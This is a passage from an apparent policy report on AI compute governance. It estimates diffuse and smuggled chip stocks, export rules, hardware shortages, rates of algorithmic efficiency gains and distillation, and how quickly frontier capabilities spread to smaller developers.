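A million ordinary gaming cards have the same nominal computing power as 50,000 H100s, more than twice the 20,000-H100 cluster that Amazon announced, but the gaming cards could not do the same work.

Memory is one obstacle. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up 140 gigabytes. It fits on two H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each, but would need 18 cards with 8 gigabytes each. Training needs several times more memory, because the chips must also store the next correction to each parameter.

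The links between the machines are a worse problem. When many chips train one model together, each works on part of the data, and they then combine their corrections before continuing. In the simplest arrangement, every machine sends a set of corrections as large as the model itself. Over a good home connection that uploads 100 megabits per second, this takes:

(140 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 bits) ÷ 10⁸ bits per second = 11,200 seconds, or about 3 hours

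Each exchange of data takes about 3 seconds over a 400-gigabit link of the kind used in AI clusters. In a training run with 10,000 such exchanges, communication would take three and a half years over home connections and less than eight hours in a data centre. Researchers are developing methods that exchange less data, and *The Closing Window* lists better distributed training among the main ways small clusters could produce a dangerous model.

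The machines also belong to millions of people who bought them for other purposes. If one owner in a hundred joined a common project and ran their computer for it eight hours a day, the available compute would fall from 7.3 million H100-equivalents to about 24,000, before any loss from slow links.

Counting operations also misses some of the improvement in data centres. Epoch AI's index measures how much work the world's AI chips can do when they run models on long, multi-step tasks. This capacity depends on memory and communication between chips as well as speed. The index grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the number of 8-bit operations per second grew 2.6-fold.

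These obstacles don't stop someone who runs or fine-tunes a model on a single machine. For that kind of misuse, the number of machines powerful enough to do it matters more than their combined speed.

### Smuggled chips

Some compute is in large, visible clusters but missing from the records of the government that wants to control it. Chips smuggled into China are the best-studied example. Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% interval of 20,000 to 800,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk later extended this estimate to 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) converts both estimates into H100-equivalents and adds its own figures.

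| Estimate | Period | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI examined both ends of the trade. At the export end, it added up indictments and press investigations that together allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly 90% of this total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that passed them on to China. In the other, Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites.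 Most of the allegations remain unproven in court.

The estimate of total smuggling then depends on what share of it was detected. If journalists and investigators detected 80%, the alleged cases imply a total of about 350,000. If they detected only 10%, the total rises to 2.8 million. Epoch AI's central assumption is 25%. After subtracting for false allegations and chips that never reached China, its median estimate is about 530,000.

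For its estimate from the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sold in a year (between about 200 and 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. The total was about 700,000. The two results are reassuringly close, but both have very wide uncertainty intervals. The method for counting dealers also comes from the CNAS study, so the four rows of the table are not independent measurements.

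Later evidence suggests the trade was at least substantial. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* considers this gap consistent with smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit trade, counted diverted chips in six months of government records and says its findings almost certainly understate the volume.

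Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, and the top of its interval is more than half. These chips are hidden mainly from the US government. Selling them is legal inside China, and dealers describe orders of 200, 300 or 2,000 chips, enough for clusters far above the 16-chip threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. If China joined such a treaty and intended to comply, its officials could probably find most of the smuggled chips.

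### Chinese chips, military sites and states outside an agreement

The same holds for the chips China makes itself. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI compute in China, at least by rated speed, but it supplied only about 3% of the world's shipments in late 2025. Its data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. That is small by American standards, but it equals at least 50,000 H100s, more than enough for a training run the size of GPT-4's. US sales records don't cover these chips, so any outside count depends on analysts, satellite images or Chinese cooperation.

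Military data centres are even harder to account for. *The Closing Window* points out that a government may be unwilling to open them to inspectors, and that even a state that has declared all its compute must still convince its rivals that it has no secret sites. Governments that expect a ban might also stockpile chips before it starts. None of the datasets above includes an estimate of military AI compute, so outsiders cannot calculate an upper limit on this uncertainty.

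The paper argues that diplomatic or economic pressure might be enough to manage a few states that refused to join an agreement, unless they already held a great deal of hardware. A country can acquire a lot quickly. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes a May 2025 deal under which the United Arab Emirates could import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Deals like this come with contracts, known buildings and a supplier who can stop deliveries, which makes the chips much easier to trace than smuggled ones. All of this depends on the buyer's and supplier's governments staying on good terms.

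### Export policy in 2026

US policy on chip exports has changed direction several times. The Biden administration's last rules, issued in January 2025, capped exports to most of the world, and the Trump administration rescinded them. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed for China. It relaxed the requirement in July, and China then restricted imports of the H20.

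A January 2026 rule allows exports of the more powerful H200 to China, up to half the number sold in the United States. Epoch AI cites a report that this could mean up to a million chips. The H200 has the same processor speed as the H100 but more memory, so a million of them would nearly double the 1.16 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies had obtained legally or made at home by the end of 2025. They would also exceed the median estimate for all chips smuggled by then. But in April 2026 Nvidia was still preparing its first shipments, and the Chip Security Act's location checks were still only a proposal before Congress.

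Legal sales give China more compute but leave regulators a record of the buyer. A ban reduces the total, but some of the compute China still gets is smuggled and goes unrecorded. People who care most about slowing Chinese developers will therefore prefer a ban, while those who hope for a treaty with China, and so want a complete inventory, have some reason to prefer legal sales.

### Shortages of memory and power

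Limited supply could slow growth on both sides of the line. An AI chip needs a processor, stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it, and a packaging process that joins them. Epoch AI found that memory and packaging, rather than processors, limited production in 2025. According to its *Our latest work*, by May 2026 memory had grown to nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, and demand for the output of AI models appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

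Gaming cards and personal computers use cheaper kinds of memory, but the same few manufacturers make them. When they devote more of their factories to memory for AI chips, less is left for everyone else. AI companies can also pay more. The H200's extra 61 gigabytes of memory cost Nvidia about $1,000, and at its usual profit margin Nvidia could charge about $4,000 more per chip. Few people would pay that for a better gaming card. A long shortage would therefore probably hold back consumer hardware more than data centres, and computers with large shared memory most of all.

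A shortage of electricity, by contrast, lowers data centres' share of compute. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts supported about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, the 22 million H100-equivalents added worldwide in the first nine months of 2026 would need about 24 gigawatts, the output of about two dozen large nuclear reactors. Egan names permits and power supply as the main domestic constraints on American data centres. These constraints hardly affect a gaming computer, which runs from an ordinary wall socket.

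### Share and absolute amount

Compute has become more concentrated since early 2024, but the amount outside the largest companies has still grown. The share held outside the five big American owners fell from 37% in early 2024 to 29% at the end of 2025. Over the same period, the world's stock grew from at most about 6.7 million H100-equivalents to 20 million, so the amount outside those five companies more than doubled, from at most about 2.5 million to 5.8 million.

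The same arithmetic applies to untracked compute. Smuggling alone may account for roughly 3% of the world's stock. If the untracked share stays at 3% and the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the untracked amount grows just as fast. The last column of the table gives the share that would keep that amount at its 2025 level.

| End of year | World stock (H100-equivalents) | 3% of the stock | Share that equals 600,000 |
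|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 million | 600,000 | 3% |
| 2026 | 50 million | 1.5 million | 1.2% |
| 2027 | 125 million | 3.8 million | 0.5% |
| 2028 | 313 million | 9.4 million | 0.2% |

The stock may not keep growing at this rate, especially if power runs short. But even at half the rate, if inspectors tracked 97% of all chips every year, the untracked 3% would keep growing in absolute terms.

Whether the untracked amount is dangerous depends on how much compute one training run needs. The largest known run when Epoch AI compiled its mid-2026 figures was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled total is 660,000 H100s. At 30% of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, that many chips would perform about 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second and finish such a run in a month. The smuggled chips could not do this because they are spread among many buyers. But a run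 the size of GPT-4's needs only about 20,000 H100s for 39 days, which is 3% of the estimated total. An inspectorate therefore needs to know the size of the largest untracked cluster as well as the untracked total, and no public estimate gives the size of that cluster.

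## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

A developer could now match GPT-4 with less compute than OpenAI used. Estimates of how fast the requirement falls range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Over three years, the low estimate gives a 27-fold reduction and the high one a reduction of more than 200,000-fold.

### Cheaper hardware and better methods

Training gets cheaper for two reasons. First, chips improve, so the same amount of money buys more operations. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that this ratio, called price performance, grows around 1.3-fold a year. Second, methods improve, so a developer needs fewer operations to reach the same result. Barnett uses a rate of about 3-fold a year for this algorithmic progress.

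The two rates multiply, because the developer buys fewer operations and pays less for each. The cost of a given capability therefore falls 3.9-fold a year (1.3 × 3). The table starts from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a rental cost of $100 million, and uses 1.3-fold annual growth in price performance in every row.

| Yearly fall in operations needed | After one year | After three years | After five years |
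|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, $77 million | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, $46 million | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, $27 million |
| 3-fold | 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, $26 million | 7.4 × 10²³ FLOP, $1.7 million | 8.2 × 10²² FLOP, $110,000 |
| 6-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, $13 million | 9.3 × 10²² FLOP, $210,000 | 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, $3,500 |
| 20-fold | 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, $3.8 million | 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, $5,700 | 6.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, $8 |

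Better methods account for most of the fall in the cost of reaching a given capability. At 3-fold a year, they cut that cost 243-fold over five years, while cheaper hardware cuts it less than 4-fold. Hardware prices do not affect a legal limit counted in operations, but they affect how many people can afford to reach it.

The $8 in the last cell is a reason to distrust long extrapolations. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, 6.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP would train a model with 100 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens. That is close to the roughly 9 billion tokens that *Pretraining progress is mostly data* gives for the dataset behind GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. It seems unlikely that such a small model could hold as much knowledge as GPT-4.

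### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers define the gain from a better method by the training compute it saves. If an old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain score and a new one needs 2.5 × 10²³, the gain is fourfold. Equivalently, a developer who uses 10²⁴ FLOP with the new method gets a model as good as the old method would produce with 4 × 10²⁴.

Hernandez and Brown applied this idea to image recognition in an early study, recounted in Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*. They rebuilt 15 popular models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark model from 2012, had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months, or about 1.7-fold a year. But the result depends heavily on the target. Old models can reach an easy target with modestly more compute, which makes newer methods look less valuable, but they may be unable to reach a hard target with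 any realistic amount of compute. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the choice of target could change the estimated pace about tenfold.

The standard historical figure for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and co-authors. They started from a formula for the error a model makes in predicting text:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

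L is the error, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that remains however large N and D become, and the other symbols are constants. To represent better methods, Ho and his co-authors treated each parameter and each token as worth exponentially more in later years. The growth rate that best fitted language models from 2012 to 2023 was about 3-fold a year for pre-training, the main stage of training before any fine-tuning.

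This approach assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. One of the paper's authors admits in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this is clearly false, and cites a critique by Parker Whitfill that growth could be up to nine times slower. Whitfill and two colleagues still arrived at 3-fold a year in their own study. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the 2024 estimate with two similar figures: a guess of about 4-fold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a 3-fold rate that researchers inferred from the price of running models. Their agreement gives the estimate limited support, because neither a guess nor a study of running costs is an independent measurement of training efficiency.

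Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability by test scores instead of error. They combined results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, on which the original GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within families that share the same methods and data. They had enough data for only three families, all from Meta, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

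The estimate is very sensitive to k, because if compute helps less, better methods must account for more of the improvement. Using the LLaMA 2 family alone gives an estimate of 4-fold a year, while using LLaMA 3.1 gives 20-fold. The full range is 1-fold to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

### The case for 16-fold to 60-fold

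*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest of the main estimates, with a simpler method. Scher took the scores of models from 2023 to 2025 on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several score levels, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had. By the median slope, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year. An average of the slopes that gave more weight to the levels Scher trusted most was about 60-fold.

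One of these lines starts with GPT-4, the first model in the data to score above 20. The line falls 8.6-fold a year from March 2023 to July 2025, or about 150-fold in total, from 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to roughly 1.3 × 10²³. The newer models match GPT-4 only on the index, which gives a lot of weight to recent kinds of test that nobody was training for in 2023.

The full results in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, depending on the capability level. The steepest line begins with Grok 3, a model from xAI that used a great deal of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less. That difference does not reflect a week of progress in efficiency. One commenter suspected that Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model, Llama 3.1-405B, were driving the headline figure. When Scher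 removed both, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter withdrew the claim but noted that this was a large drop in the average for the loss of two models, and preferred the median. The median does seem the better measure, since the average depends on a few very steep lines and on weights that Scher chose by judgement.

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth as much compute to train, and did better on most tests. A tenfold reduction in that time is equivalent to about 40-fold a year. But much of the newer model's advantage comes from writing out long chains of reasoning before it answers, which shifts some of the compute from training to use. Without the additional training for this reasoning, the two models score about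 the same, so the tenfold reduction in pre-training compute appears to be real.

The table compares the main estimates. Its second row excludes distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's outputs.

| Estimate | Method | Main data | Yearly fall in compute needed | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Statistical model of prediction error, pre-training only | Language models from 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64, as later recalculated |
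| Ho and colleagues | Statistical model of test scores, without distilled models | 12 LLaMA models, used to measure the effect of compute | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Lowest compute yet used at each score | Models from 2023 to 2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold | 2 to 200, around a best guess of 20 |
| Epoch AI | One researcher's judgement | Published estimates | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The uncertainty ranges are of different kinds, but all four allow anything between 2-fold and 50-fold. The 3-fold figure is probably too low for today's models, since it leaves out everything developers do after pre-training and its data end before reasoning models appeared. Scher's commenter, who was sceptical of the method, also thought 3-fold too low for copying an existing capability. The higher estimates may be too high, because developers have had more opportunity to train later models for the tests or on leaked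 test questions, and both inflate the apparent gain. Epoch AI is most confident in the rough claim that compute requirements fall several-fold a year. It cites OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a standard test of knowledge. That comparison implies a fall of only 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

### Catching up and pushing ahead

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher's rate measures catch-up, which is how quickly people learn to reproduce an existing capability with less compute. Anyone can measure this from release dates, test scores and compute estimates. The other quantity is frontier progress, which is how much new methods improve the best models at a given amount of compute. Measuring it directly would require training a giant model with old methods, which nobody has reason to do, so researchers usually train a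 few small models the old way and extrapolate.

Catching up can be faster because followers know that the goal is achievable, may know how the leader got there, and can train on the leader's outputs. But a better method may be worth more at the frontier, if extra compute brings less and less improvement there. Scher thinks it is unclear how strongly this happens on practical tasks.

The rate of catch-up matters more for diffuse compute, because it determines how soon small actors can reproduce a known capability. How far the largest developers get in the meantime depends on the rate of progress at the frontier. A 60-fold yearly fall in the compute needed for imitation therefore doesn't mean that the leading developer gets 60 times as much progress from a fixed budget.

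### Whether the rates will last

Past rates have not been steady. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its own capability index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before, around when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The index reflects extra compute as well as better methods, so it does not isolate algorithmic progress. But the change shows how quickly a trend can become out of date. When Ho and colleagues extended the trend up to September 2024, their forecast slightly underestimated progress over the following year.

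Comparisons over short periods are the easiest to misuse. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million. Estimates can also look implausible over long periods. If efficiency improved 10-fold a year, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than those behind GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, yet the two models have broadly similar designs.

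Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would score 65 on the index with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP of training. That would be a 20-fold reduction from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 in September 2025 after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. His 80% interval was 2-fold to 200-fold. The sceptical commenter predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about a 13-fold reduction, so their forecasts were closer than their argument suggested. The date has now passed, but the forecasts may be hard to judge, because that requires reliable compute estimates for a year's worth of models and Scher expected the tests in the index to change.

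### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade, one at a time and then together. Most changes made after 2017 saved less than half the compute. All the tested changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

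Gundlach and colleagues found a total gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, including estimates for improvements they did not test, such as better data. The 2024 paper found a 22,000-fold gain over the same period. Gundlach and colleagues think two changes explain most of the gap because their benefits grow with the size of the training run. The larger change is the move from LSTMs, an older type of language model, to the Transformer, the design almost all current language models use. The other is a better division of compute between parameters and training data, known as the Chinchilla rule.

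To see how the Transformer's advantage changes, they trained both designs at a range of sizes. At an easy target the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute, and at a harder one 29 times less. They extended the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they took as typical of notable models in 2023:

352 (Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla rule) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360-fold

Measured logarithmically, the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of this gain. At only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might have been about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from a decade of Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

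If this is right, small developers have gained much less from better algorithms than the published rates imply. A method that saves a large laboratory 99% of its compute may save a smaller share in a home user's small run. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Successive versions of one modern design, trained with increasing compute, appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but they show no progress when compared with an ordinary Transformer, because their advantage over it stays constant at twofold.

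The experiments are better evidence that scale matters than they are for any particular number, because the numbers depend on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer tested had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. Extending the trend to the scale of 2023 models means extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude, so a small error in the slope would greatly change the result. The 2024 paper also looked for changes of this kind in its historical data and reported that they were negligible. But compute and methods improved together over those years, so their effects are hard to separate in that data.

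*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding and illustrates it with an extreme model, in which C is capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A rises from 100 to 1,000. A developer with T = 10 gains nothing, because T was already the smaller number, so C stays at 100. For a developer with T = 1,000, C rises from 100,000 to 1,000,000. Another explanation the paper offers for the historical pattern is that developers had ever more compute, so they looked for methods that would use it. Under a lasting limit on compute, researchers might instead look for methods that work well on small hardware, and we could infer little from past experience about how many they would find.

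### How much compute an innovation needs

A cap on compute could also slow the search for better methods, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. To study this, Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models. For each innovation, he estimated the number of operations reported in the original paper and the speed of the hardware.

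Many innovations took surprisingly little compute to develop. The original Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, including side experiments, on a single machine with eight of Nvidia's older P100 chips. Nine innovations needed almost no compute, often because they do the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers can check that the answer is unchanged without training a model. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model over many chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

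Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could have developed under either of two strict limits: the compute used to train GPT-2, or a maximum of eight H100s. Each limit would have blocked only about half of the innovations. This count treats all innovations as equally valuable, but the Transformer accounts for most of the gain in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, and researchers developed it on a machine with about a hundredth of the speed of eight H100s.

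The estimates leave out failed experiments and the later work to confirm that an idea holds up in large models. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." If gains depend on scale, researchers with small clusters may also discard methods that would have worked well in large models. However, researchers under a cap would adapt, for example by running small machines for longer or ending weak experiments early. A cap would probably make confirming ideas harder, with less effect on coming up with them.

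The compute used to develop algorithmic innovations is also growing. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount, the number of operations used rose about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used rose about 2.1-fold. If this continues, the median innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP, so a compute cap would block more innovations than in the past. Barnett still concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. In *The Closing Window*, he writes that governments would probably need some restrictions on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months.

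### Better data and distillation

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. Beren Millidge argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and Epoch AI finds the argument largely persuasive. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but they now filter the text heavily, adjust the mixture of subjects and add text written by other models. A comparison by Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* supports Millidge's argument for 2019 to 2025, though they caution against the simplest reading of their result. Millidge also sees signs that new algorithms, including reinforcement learning and changes to model design, have begun to matter more.

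This makes scale dependence less reassuring than it seemed. Better data might help small training runs as much as large ones, and anyone can download a dataset once its creator has published it. Gundlach and colleagues did not test the effect of data themselves, but they cite a study in which most historical web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, although a tenfold gain was claimed for the newest one.

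Distillation is the clearest case of data replacing compute. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of Google's BERT with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute.

Distillation reduces the compute needed to train the student, but someone must first train the teacher. If training BERT took 100 units of compute, training DistilBERT took 3, for a total of 103. Most estimates of training compute include only the 3. A student also does not usually surpass its teacher by much, so distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities without giving the leading developer a low-compute way to build something better. Fast catch-up may therefore depend on someone continuing to use large amounts of compute to build leading models.

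Researchers disagree about whether to count gains from distillation. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models because they wanted to measure what a model's own training compute achieves. Scher includes them because followers will use whatever teacher models are available. Scher's choice is more useful for a regulator concerned with diffuse compute, since a distilled model is just as capable however its developer obtained the training data. The difference may be modest in practice, because developers often don't say whether they used distillation, and Ho and colleagues found similar rates when they put the known cases back in.

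Because followers depend on a leader's models, governments and companies have some control over how fast compute requirements fall. A company can refuse to serve customers who are copying its model, and Scher mentions reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's employees. Halting frontier training would also stop the supply of stronger teacher models. Neither measure affects open-weight models that people have already downloaded, which they can keep using as teachers indefinitely.

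### The falling cost of running a model

The price of using a model has fallen even faster than the cost of training one, at least by the most common measure, price per token. In an appendix to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher finds that the price per token for a given score fell 37-fold a year at the median level and 82-fold in his weighted average. He also quotes an OpenAI estimate of 40-fold and Epoch AI figures of 9-fold, 40-fold and 900-fold for three levels of capability.

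The price per completed task has fallen much more slowly. In a separate 2025 study that Scher quotes, Gundlach and co-authors multiplied the price of a token by the number of tokens each model used, and found that the cost of a given benchmark result fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

The two measures differ because newer models generate more tokens per answer. Suppose last year's model costs $10 per million tokens and answers a question in 1,000 tokens, so each answer costs one cent. This year's equally good model costs 25 cents per million tokens but generates 8,000 tokens, mostly reasoning, so each answer costs a fifth of a cent. The price per token has fallen 40-fold, but the price per answer has fallen only 5-fold. In the Qwen comparison, the newer model costs more to use than the one it replaced, because its price per token is about the same and it needs many more tokens.

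Scher thinks these running costs matter little for catastrophic risk. He cites a study in which a model produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each, which would deter few criminals. His commenter replies that today's models are far from being able to cause a catastrophe, and that running them for a long time on the hardest tasks they can now do costs enough to matter. A capability that needs days of reasoning on a large cluster is less accessible than its training cost suggests.

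Retail prices also fall when chips get cheaper and when companies compete for customers. After removing both effects, Gundlach and co-authors attribute a roughly 3-fold fall in price each year to better algorithms. This rate is more relevant to someone who runs an open-weight model on a computer they already own. They don't pay per token, but each extra reasoning token makes them wait longer for an answer.

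## Do the largest holders of compute stay ahead?

When the compute needed for a capability falls, developers with small budgets can reach it, but those with large budgets can use the same efficiency gain to train a better model. A leader can therefore keep its advantage in compute while everyone's models improve. How much that advantage helps depends on the task, because on some tasks performance soon reaches a point where a thousand times more compute improves it very little.

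### A model of efficiency and access

Pilz, Heim and Brown describe this process with a simple model in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). They adapted the idea from Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe's *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which made the same argument about training data. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a shorter version of the 2023 paper, by Pilz and colleagues, in 2025.

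In the model, money buys operations and operations produce performance:

b = fₕ(i)

p = fₐ(b)

Here i is the investment in training compute, in dollars, b is the number of operations it buys, and p is the performance of the finished model on a direct measure, such as its error in predicting text. The function fₕ represents the price performance of hardware, and fₐ represents algorithmic efficiency. Together they give:

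p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Both functions rise over time as chips and methods improve.

If investment stays fixed, performance therefore rises from year to year. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect. Because performance falls smoothly as the budget shrinks, a developer who only wants to match last year's performance can do so with a smaller budget. This is the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

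Pilz and colleagues distinguish an AI model's performance from its capabilities, which are what it can do in the real world, such as solving coding problems. In their framework, a developer gains a capability once its model's performance passes a certain level.

### Three developers and one capability

Suppose capability X costs $100 million to train today. A large laboratory spends $100 million on its biggest training run, a mid-sized firm spends $1 million and an individual spends $1,000. Their budgets stay the same, and the cost of X falls 3.9-fold a year, the rate that follows from a threefold yearly gain in methods. The firm can afford X after the cost falls 100-fold, which takes ln 100 ÷ ln 3.9, or about 3.4 years. The individual needs a 100,000-fold fall, which takes about 8.5 years.

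The table compares the laboratory's largest run by then with the run that X requires, after adjusting for better methods.

| Years from now | Who can now train X | Laboratory's run, constant budget | Laboratory's run, budget tripling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The laboratory | 1 × X | 1 × X |
| 3.4 | The firm | 100 × X | 4,100 × X |
| 8.5 | The individual | 100,000 × X | 1.1 billion × X |

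Suppose a more dangerous capability, Y, needs ten times as much compute as X. With a constant budget, the laboratory reaches Y after 1.7 years, when the firm is halfway to X. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz's summary of the paper, calls the time between the leader's discovery of a capability and its spread to others the "critical period". Governments can use this period to prepare, provided the leader tells them what it has found.

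The last column uses a growth rate from *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which estimates that leading developers have roughly tripled their spending on training compute each year. This growth cannot go on for long, because by year 8.5 the laboratory would be spending over $1 trillion on one run. While it lasts, smaller developers fall further behind. The firm needs 3.4 years to match the laboratory's first model, but five years to match the one the laboratory trains in year two.

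### What widens and narrows the lead

The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that better hardware and methods reach everyone equally, and that each developer has only the models it trains. In practice, the leaders' budgets have grown much faster than anyone else's. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023.

Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* suggests that better efficiency may encourage this spending. The outcome depends on how easily AI can replace other goods and services. If it replaces them easily, companies will shift more of their spending to AI as it gets cheaper.

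Secrecy also widens the lead. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and training methods in 2019, but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues expect secret methods to spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs. Google's and Amazon's internal teams also probably get their companies' own chips earlier and more cheaply than outside customers do. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest that even published methods may help large developers more than small ones. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) criticises earlier estimates of progress for ignoring this possibility.

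Publishing a model's weights reduces the laboratory's lead. The individual in the example waits 8.5 years to train X, but if the laboratory publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware can run X the same day. Theft could have the same effect, and Pilz and colleagues mention competitors, governments and major terrorist groups as possible thieves.

According to Fogelson and colleagues, cheaper open-weight models have often matched expensive proprietary ones in less than a year. *Small models, big threats* (2026) adds that capabilities are moving from large systems into models that run on consumer devices, through techniques such as storing parameters less precisely and giving a model more time to reason. Someone who only wants to use a capability will therefore have a much shorter wait than the training costs in the table suggest.

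The lead also shrinks when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute gains the leader almost nothing while others catch up. Some ceilings are practical rather than technical. A voice-controlled device with a fixed list of commands does not become more useful by recognising rarer words.

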